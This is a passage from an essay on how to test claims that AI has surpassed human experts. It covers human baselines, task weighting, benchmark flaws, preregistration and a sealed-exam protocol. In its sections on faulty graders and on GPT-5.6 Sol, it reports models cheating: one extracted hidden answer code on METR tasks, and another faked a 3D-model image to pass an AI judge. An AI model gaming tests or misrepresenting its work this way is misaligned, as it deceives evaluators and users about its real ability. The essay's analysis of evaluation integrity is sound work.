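| AI system | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | What the person adds to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Second | 60 | 90 | 92 | 2 |
| Third | 60 | 98 | 98 | 0 |

None of the three systems outperforms a person who is using it, although the person using the third contributes nothing. Someone who only copies the AI's answers will always tie with it. The AI can outperform its users only if they make its work worse, for example by overruling correct answers. Because the baseline improves along with the AI, "AI has not surpassed people who use AI" could remain true however capable AI becomes.

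Measuring what the person adds is more informative, as in Genewein and colleagues' "human obsolescence" definition. *ChatBench* (2025) shows how to collect some of the data this requires. In its main study, 650 people answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with a chatbot. The chatbot's score on its own poorly predicted how well people did with it, so researchers have to test the combination directly.

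Another solution is to limit the person's tools to those available on a set date. A test could compare a new system with professionals who have a week to work and can use a named older model, such as GPT-5.

Chess shows how people's contribution to teams with computers can shrink. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, two amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of such partnerships, quotes Garry Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process is better than a very powerful machine alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person's advice rarely helps them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues from this history that the advantage of a person aided by a machine may be temporary.

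Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that chess is a simple game with few sources of error. They predicted that in messier tasks, such as forecasting elections and other events or persuading people to act against their own interests, AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

The evidence against the forecasting prediction is suggestive but weak. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) accepts claims by people with AI forecasting systems that they are beating prediction markets and the stock market. But people who lost money with similar systems have less reason to talk about it. The comparison group is also unusual, because the other traders may be using AI too.

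Hackenburg and colleagues' results count against the general idea of the persuasion prediction more than its exact wording. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interests, and giving a few pence to charity is at most a tiny sacrifice. The experiment also didn't include human persuaders who had AI's help during the conversation. Such help might not add much, since a person who read every 294-word message before sending it would lose some of AI's speed.

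A person aided by AI is still the right comparison for some decisions. A hospital that expects criminals to attack its computers with AI will use AI to defend them, and it needs to know how well that defense would work. But this comparison assumes that the defenders' AI does what they ask. If the most capable system is the attacker, the defenders can't use it, and the system should be compared with a person using the best AI that still follows their instructions.

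## Which tasks count and how they are weighted

Whether an AI outperforms people depends on which tasks we compare them on, as well as which people we choose. An AI might beat every accountant at finding errors in a spreadsheet and lose to most of them at calming a client who owes back taxes. To claim that it outperforms accountants at 90 percent of their work, we need a task distribution, which is the set of tasks the claim covers and the weight given to each kind.

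### How to describe a set of tasks

Opinion pollsters have the same problem with people. The population is everyone the poll is about, such as the adults in a country. The sampling frame is the list from which the pollster draws names, such as a phone directory. The pollster may exclude some people on purpose, such as prisoners, and a phone directory also leaves out anyone without a phone. The pollster then weights each answer. If too few young people responded, the pollster may count each of their answers twice.

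A test of AI involves the same four choices. The population might be all the paid work that people do on computers. Nobody has a complete list of that work, so researchers draw tasks from a more manageable source, such as a government database of occupations. They exclude tasks that are hard to test, such as winning back a customer over several months. Then they decide how much each remaining task counts.

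Many definitions of superintelligence use the phrase "virtually all domains" without specifying which domains count or how to weight them. Suppose two researchers each list 20 domains, one using the departments of a university and the other using the headings of a jobs website. Physics, chemistry and biology take up three places on the first list but may share one on the second, where nursing, sales and child care each have their own. The same system could outperform people in 19 domains on the first list but only nine on the second.

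How tasks are weighted can matter as much as which tasks are included. Suppose a system beats its comparator on 95 percent of tasks in mathematics and coding, 70 percent in writing and analysis, and 20 percent of long projects, and the threshold for superintelligence is 75 percent overall. If the three groups count equally, the system scores about 62 percent and falls short. If mathematics and coding make up 60 percent of the score, writing and analysis 30 percent, and long projects 10 percent, it scores 80 percent and qualifies as superintelligent.

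| Kind of task | Tasks the system wins | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 95% | 60% | 10% |
| Writing and analysis | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Long projects | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | | **80%** | **47.5%** |

With the first weights, the average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 80, so the system passes. With the second, it is 0.1 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 47.5, so it fails, although its performance hasn't changed.

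We can work out which weights let it pass. Let $a$ be the weight on mathematics and coding and $c$ the weight on long projects, which leaves $1 - a - c$ for writing and analysis. The system passes if

$$95a + 70(1 - a - c) + 20c \ge 75, \quad \text{or} \quad a \ge 0.2 + 2c.$$

The system therefore passes only if the weight on mathematics and coding is at least 20 percentage points more than twice the weight on long projects. If long projects carry more than about 27 percent of the total weight, the system fails however we divide the rest.

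The word "superintelligence" doesn't specify how to weight tasks, so honest people could choose very different weights. A consultant's week might consist of 90 ten-minute tasks and one 25-hour project. The project is about 1 percent of her tasks but 62.5 percent of her working time. Counting tasks makes sense for someone who wants to know how many of them AI could handle, but an employer who wants to know how much of her time it could save should count hours.

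### Office tasks, freelance projects and mental abilities

*GDPval*, from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it covers the mainly digital occupations that contribute most to total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), summarizes a few of them, including preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker and answering a question about a government savings plan.

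Experts in each occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 percent of comparisons. These results come from 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, so an occupation with a million workers counts the same as one with 50,000.

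GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, private data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each task also comes with full instructions, whereas in a real job, much of the work can be finding out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they performed worse.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. It excluded categories that require physical labor, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. That left 43 categories, and the final 240 projects cover 23 of them, plus some kinds of work that Upwork doesn't list. Tutoring and project management are missing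 because they involve clients or teams.

Most of the projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and audio production. On average, they took people 29 hours and cost $633. An AI succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's and think a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

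The index also shows that weights can reverse a real ranking. Grok 4 ranked above GPT-5 by share of projects completed, 2.1 percent to 1.7 percent, but below it by the value of those projects, $858 to $1,180. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, tests mental abilities instead of jobs. It divides them into ten domains, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and several kinds of memory, and each domain counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57.

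The domains come from psychological theory, which gives some protection against picking favorable ones. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, nobody can drop a domain after seeing a model's results without openly revising the definition. But the weights and some of the boundaries between domains were new choices made for AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of 16 human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues removed six physical or sensory ones. The original list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, while *A Definition of AGI* counts them as two. GPT-5 earned 0 of 10 points for storage and 4 of 10 for retrieval. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise its total from 57 to 61 percent.

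Including physical skills again would make a much larger difference. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system without that ability could score at most 50 percent, even if it were perfect at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skills out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. That is reasonable for a definition of *cognitive* ability, but a perfect score under their definition would not show that a system could work as a plumber.

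### Why the verdicts differ

GPT-5 took all three tests in 2025. Its GDPval result comes from CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Digital work in the largest US sectors | Remote freelance work | Mental abilities of a well-educated adult |
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects | Adapted psychological tests |
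| Equal weight for each | Occupation | Project | Ability |
| Success means | Matching or beating a professional's work | Work that a client would accept | Points for each ability |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% | 57% |

A journalist could use these figures to report either that GPT-5 was more than halfway to human-level intelligence or that it could do almost none of the work people pay for. The two claims are compatible because a project usually requires several abilities. If a project has six steps and a system has a 60 percent chance of completing each one, independently of the others, it will finish the project less than 5 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures happened because agents could not check their own work, especially when checking required looking at a building design or playing a game.

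The gap between the two tests of paid work needs a different explanation. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which AI does well, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly involve producing pictures, sound and video. They add that the freelance projects take people about four times as long. The type of work looks like the stronger explanation, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that newer models did no worse on projects that took people longer. An AI may finish hours' worth of coding in minutes but fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could transcribe quickly.

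The gap remained as models improved. In February 2026, the best scores were 74 percent on GDPval, from GPT-5.2 Pro, and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index, from Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent on the index's freelance projects, or 16.1 percent according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Some of this increase may come from a better harness, the software around the model. The testers now allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional programs, and had a second AI criticize the work until it improved.

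Scale Labs, which runs the index's evaluations, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent, or 51 and 50 of the 240 projects. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, the same two models pass 43.4 and 42.6 percent, about twice the rate. The top model on that test, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 percent of tasks but has an average score of 77.4 percent, presumably because that score gives partial credit. It would meet a 75 percent threshold based on average score but miss one based on tasks passed by nearly 30 points.

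A newer model may also do better on one set of tasks and worse on another. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 69 percent on a test of business workflows, compared with 60 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But on its own version of GDPval, Astra was about 45 Elo points behind, which means Sol should win about 56 percent of comparisons. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have stopped too soon.

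### Averages and coverage rules

An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the ten-domain score for this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent for speed and 0 percent for storing memories. It gets nine points for these two domains, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

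This objection applies to a score of 57 percent but not to the threshold for AGI, because *A Definition of AGI* requires 100 percent, and an average can reach 100 only if every domain does. The objection would apply to a definition of superintelligence as 80 percent on a similar scale of superhuman abilities, because a system could score zero in two of ten domains and still qualify.

A coverage rule instead sets a minimum win rate for each group of tasks and counts the groups in which a system meets it. The system in the earlier example won 95, 70 and 20 percent of tasks in its three groups. If the minimum is 75 percent, it passes in only one group, and changing the weights used for the average doesn't affect that count.

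The most explicit coverage rule for superintelligence comes from Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The title refers to a scale that ranks civilizations by the energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0, for fixed automation, to AAI-5, for superintelligence. The tests are divided into $N$ "families" of similar tasks, and the agent's margin in family $F_i$ is

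$$m(F_i) = \frac{q_A(F_i) - q_H(F_i)}{\sigma_\Delta(F_i)}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta(F_i) = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

- $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average quality of the agent's work and of the human experts' work, from 0 to 1.
- $n_i$ is the number of tasks in the family.
- $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the agent's lead, which measures how much the lead varies from task to task.
- $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard error, which measures how uncertain the average lead is.

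The agent is superhuman in a family if its margin is at least $\zeta$ (zeta), for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families in which this is true:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{m(F_i) \ge \zeta\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. An agent needs $\Gamma \ge 0.95$ to reach AAI-5.

The 95 percent threshold replaces "virtually all" with a number, but under the same requirement the margin must also reach $\zeta$ in *every* family, so the real threshold is 100 percent. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder". An agent that was superhuman in 19 families out of 20 would meet the first condition but fail the second, so quoting only the 95 percent figure describes an easier test.

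A more serious fault is that the margin grows with the number of tasks even if the agent's lead stays the same, because the formula divides by the standard error.

| Average lead | Standard deviation | Tasks in the family | Margin | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2,500 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 9 | 1.5 | No |

The agent in the second row is barely better than the experts, and the one in the third row may be far better. The formula measures how confident we can be that the agent is ahead, but Good and Bostrom required the agent to be *far* ahead. Chojecki could fix this by also requiring a minimum lead, such as 0.2.

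Someone also has to divide the tasks into families, and the division can change the result. If an agent is superhuman in nine families out of ten, its coverage is 90 percent and it fails. If we split each of those nine families into three, and the agent is superhuman in all the parts, its coverage rises to 27 out of 28, or 96 percent, and it passes. Splitting families doesn't help the agent meet the stricter condition, because it still isn't superhuman in the tenth family.

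Chojecki requires developers to publish $\zeta$ and some other values in advance, which stops them from adjusting those values to suit a result but doesn't show that the values are sensible. The definition also leaves people to choose the experts, or to use the best existing software in their place. A separate requirement scores how often the agent adds new tools and improves itself, and the constants in that score can differ between leaderboards. An agent that far surpassed every expert in every family would not qualify if its developer had prevented it from changing itself. In Good's view, such a machine would be *able* to design better machines, but he didn't make doing so part of his definition.

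### Faulty tasks

All these calculations assume that a correct answer earns a point. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

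The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, though the other 362 may also have faults. Even 16 percent could decide whether a system meets a threshold. If a programmer solved all 500 problems correctly but had every solution to those 82 rejected, they would score 83.6 percent and miss a threshold of 90, while a weaker programmer who had memorized the accepted answers could pass.

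In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points. If the answer key were wrong on three problems, a perfect mathematician would score 40 out of 43, or 93 percent, and miss a threshold of 95 percent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on Tier 4, which would hardly be possible if many answers in the key were wrong. Scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable, because a model could gain points without improving.

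Some tasks become faulty with age. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of GDPval's public tasks are written from the perspective of a date that has now passed. One asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write now that anyone can look up what happened. Two others have become harder because they rely on web pages that are no longer accessible.

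The grader can be faulty too. Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It was far too generous to newer ones, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.3 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and current AI is still poor at operating 3D software. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but not for deciding whether any of them has reached a threshold.

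Checking only the problems that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, can introduce a new bias. It finds tests that are too strict but misses those that are too lenient, because problems whose tests accept wrong solutions look solved. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 10 have tests that reject correct solutions and 10 have tests that accept anything. A model that can solve 70 percent of each kind would get credit for 56 of the 80 sound problems, none of the strict ones and all 10 of the lenient ones, for a score of 66 percent. If an audit removed only the strict problems, the score would rise to 66 out of 90, or 73 percent. The score would then be three points above the model's true ability instead of four points below it. To catch lenient tests, auditors should also check a random sample of the problems that models appear to have solved.

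## Fixing the tasks, comparator and threshold in advance

Anyone who chooses the weights, the human comparison or the list of faulty tasks after seeing a model's results can make the model pass a threshold without noticing. Many psychologists and medical researchers now guard against the same problem by preregistering their studies. Before collecting data, they publish a dated record of what they will test, how they will measure it and what result would count as success.

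### Evidence from psychology

A psychologist who measures several outcomes and reports only the best one has the same advantage as a company that chooses among ten definitions afterward. If she tests a useless training course on five independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, she has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one such benefit. Researchers call this kind of selection p-hacking, after the p-value used to judge significance, and it doesn't require intent to deceive.

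*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did.

In a registered report, a strict form of preregistration, reviewers judge the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

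The 96 percent figure is hard to believe. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, only about 80 percent of the results would be positive. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports are less affected by selective publication of positive results, inflated rates of false positives, or both. But their comparison was not an experiment, and researchers may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about, which would explain part of the gap.

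### Preregistration in AI research

Experiments on AI make p-hacking easier because another attempt takes little effort. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it. The versions differed in details such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on which version she reported, a researcher could have concluded that language models show anchoring as people do, that they show none, or that they show the reverse.

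Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price is the reason to preregister, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, had already proposed a short template for machine learning, partly because researchers reuse test data without meaning to. Vaccaro's template asks for the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on retries and computing, and how many versions the researcher tried in pilot tests. A dishonest researcher could still try many versions, register the one that worked and lie about the pilot tests. Vaccaro accepts this but argues that a public record makes the lie riskier.

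Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, offer stronger protection by registering a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. In one of their two tasks, language models had to identify AI-written reviews among scientific peer reviews from 2020, when people presumably wrote all of them. A prompt therefore produced a false result if it made a model label at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written. On 25 March 2026, Thomas and colleagues registered 11 combinations of prompts and settings, along with a rule for choosing the next model, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. Seven of the combinations had produced a false result on the previous model, but only one of those seven did so on Grok 4.20.

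Seven cases is a small sample, but across all 20 models tested, about 73 percent of the false results disappeared on the next model. An AI company couldn't rely on this protection when testing its own model, since its staff may have used the model for months before release. The company would have to register its plan before its own testing began, and use tasks that someone else keeps secret.

Some researchers already preregister their AI studies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their persuasion experiments. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, registered its plan and lists where it deviated from that plan. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI that makes quick decisions in a video game and on a simulated conveyor belt, defined failure, partial success and strong success numerically in advance. Its researchers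 also tested their analysis software on cases with known answers before running it on the results.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) recorded a hash of each plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any character of the file changes the code. The hash shows that nobody has edited the plan since it was recorded, but not when the plan was written. The study's dated file history puts the first plan at 22:41 on 12 August 2026 and the first data at 23:58, though a date from an independent registry would be more convincing.

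Such care is still unusual. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and metric, the report omitted at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

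| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose OpenAI had promised a model with a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the target under the first rule and met it under the other two.

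METR did have a rule that cheating counts as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Somebody still has to detect the cheating, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The rule may also underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for an employer who wants finished work.

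### GPT-6 Astra and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the ARC test, gives a model unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter.

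OpenAI had argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI says its products use both settings, so a test without them underestimates what customers get.

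ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. One score would meet a threshold of 80 percent and the other would not, so anyone who set a threshold would also have to name the harness.

Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still about eight times Sol's score.

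### FrontierMath Erdős and the budget

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures, and often don't disclose the cost or how much people helped. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that avoids these faults. Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, without human help, and has to write a proof or disproof in Lean within $300 and 72 hours of working time.

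GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five across all attempts, including later ones with larger budgets and different setups. Those attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI published the five solutions but kept the score at two, or 3 percent.

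The fixed $300 limit also decided whether to count a third problem that Astra solved in the official run. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. The solution appeared to be within budget, but it cost $405 at Astra's real prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. Their correction is imperfect, because the harness showed Astra a remaining budget of about $140 when it had already spent the full $300. Astra might have worked differently if it had been given the correct figure.

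Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The page separates these solutions from the official runs. Otherwise, a reader might mistake 17 out of 68, or 25 percent, for a single model's score.

### A protocol for a claim of superintelligence

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam for language models and explains why no single safeguard is enough. Secret tasks don't stop a developer from choosing a favorable harness, a shared harness doesn't stop a model from training on leaked tasks, and neither stops a company from hiding a bad result. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a company could combine the safeguards to test a claim of superintelligence.

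1. State the claim. "This version of our system outperforms experienced professionals in at least 18 of 20 families of cognitive work." The company should also state what it will announce if the system fails.

2. Define the sampling frame. An independent group takes a government list of occupations, keeps those that people can do entirely on a computer, and sorts their tasks into 20 families of equal weight. It publishes its reasons for excluding anything, then draws 50 tasks at random from each family.

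3. Seal the tasks. The group publishes a hash of them and shows them to nobody at the company. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, does this for its 1,200 test questions, and a developer who wants a score has to ask the test's creators to run it.

4. Choose the comparator and its aids. Each task goes to a professional with at least ten years' experience, who may use a search engine and a named older model such as GPT-5. Aids for the AI matter too. ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so when another harness let Astra write its own software, ARC Prize treated the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

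5. Fix the budget. Both sides get eight hours per task and one attempt, and the system may use $500 of computing at published prices. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) found that only 13 percent of the documents it examined reported the budget for drawing out a model's best performance.

6. Freeze the harness. The company publishes its code before the test. If it wants results from both a generic harness and its own, it has to specify which one decides the claim.

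7. Define cheating and count it as failure. Two reviewers read the records of every task, and a third settles disagreements. The same rule applies to the professionals, who might pay somebody else to do the work. The company also publishes the score under the other treatments of cheating.

8. Set the threshold. The system wins a task if graders prefer its work to the professional's, and a tie counts against it. It passes a family with 32 wins out of 50, and the whole test with 18 families.

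9. Decide how to handle faulty tasks. Referees check every task, including those that the system won, without knowing who won. They replace any faulty task with one from a sealed reserve, which both sides then attempt.

10. Appoint an independent scorer. In the second round of First Proof, thirty referees graded 39 submissions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written them. At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems.

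11. Publish whatever the result. The plan should be public from the start, or the company could register several tests privately and reveal only the one its system passed. Chojecki also requires checksums and snapshots of the work, so that others can check what happened.

The last two steps are difficult when the company controls access to the system. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol because the report drew on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on that information. A company can remove this doubt by giving up the right to block such conclusions in a contract signed before the test.

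The test would cost up to $1.3 million, plus the graders' pay. The professionals would cost $800,000 for 1,000 tasks at $100 an hour, and the system would cost up to $500,000. A company about to announce superintelligence could afford that, though a university might not be able to.

### Twenty families of fifty tasks

If there were no ties, a system exactly as good as the professionals would win about 25 of the 50 tasks in a family. If a system wins 32, or 64 percent, the 95 percent interval for its true win rate runs from 50.1 to 75.9 percent by the standard Wilson formula. Thirty-two is the fewest wins that put the whole interval above one half.

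Now suppose the system truly has a 70 percent chance of winning each task in every family. The chance that it passes one family is the chance of getting 32 or more wins:

$$q = \sum_{k=32}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{50-k} \approx 0.859.$$

Here $k$ is the number of wins, and $\binom{50}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ tasks the system wins. The chance that it passes at least 18 of the 20 families is

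$$\sum_{j=18}^{20} \binom{20}{j}\, q^{j}\, (1-q)^{20-j} \approx 0.45,$$

where $j$ is the number of families it passes. A system that is better than the professionals in every family therefore fails the test more than half the time. On average it passes 17.2 families, just below the threshold.

| True win rate in every family | Chance of passing one family | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
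| 50% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 60% | 34% | About 1 in 4 million |
| 65% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 86% | 45% |
| 75% | 97% | 98% |
| 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The test hardly ever passes a system that is only as good as the professionals, although such a system has a 48 percent chance of passing at least one family by luck. Its company could then claim "superhuman performance" in that family. Because the test is so strict, a failure doesn't show that the system is no better than people. The company could register a middle verdict of "inconclusive" for, say, 10 to 17 families.

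The plan needs to specify even the formula for the interval. A more cautious formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, requires 33 wins per family instead of 32, which lowers the 70 percent system's chance of passing the test from 45 percent to 16 percent.

The calculation assumes that the system has the same chance of winning each task and that the results are independent. If it won 60 percent of tasks in ten families and 80 percent in the other ten, its average would still be 70 percent, but it would pass the test less than 1 percent of the time. If the 50 tasks in a family were 25 pairs of near-duplicates, so that whoever won one also won the other, a system no better than the professionals would pass in that family 11 percent of the time instead of 3 percent.

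The number of tasks matters too. Chojecki requires only five per family. With five tasks, a system would have to win all of them for the Wilson interval to stay above one half, and a system with a 70 percent chance of winning each task would do so only 17 percent of the time.

With 200 tasks per family, the 70 percent system would almost always pass the test. But a system would then need only 114 wins, or 57 percent, to pass a family. A very large test could therefore pass a system with a tiny lead, which is the same fault that Chojecki's margin has.

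To test for the large margin in Good's and Bostrom's definitions, the company could instead require the whole interval to be above 75 percent, which would take 44 wins out of 50. It could also redefine a win, for example as matching the professional's work in a tenth of the time.

### Saturation and leaks

Tests of AI become too easy quickly. On the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent. A company might register a hard test and find a year later that every leading model passes it.

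This makes the test useless for ranking the models, but if five systems beat the professionals, the claim that they outperform people is still true of all five. If developers had spent the year training on very similar tasks, however, success might not carry over to other work. The independent group can reduce this risk by drawing the tasks shortly before the test.

Fixing the measure early also makes it possible to show that a prediction was wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would need more actions than people to solve a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its expectation had been wrong. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it could decline to call Astra an AGI without changing its standard.

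Secret tasks can leak, and secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* distinguishes at least five kinds and argues that a private test set deals with only one. Another kind arises during the test, so nobody can rule it out when the tasks are released. For instance, an agent with internet access might find a published solution to its task.

Some leaks are easy to repair. *MedPhysBench* can generate new questions from a new secret key. Epoch AI can leave out any Erdős problem solved before a model's training data ends, and compare all models on the rest. Neither method would work as well for professional tasks that took experts weeks to write. For those tasks, the simplest precaution is to use them once, publish them and write new ones for the next claim.

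### Bad definitions and unexpected discoveries

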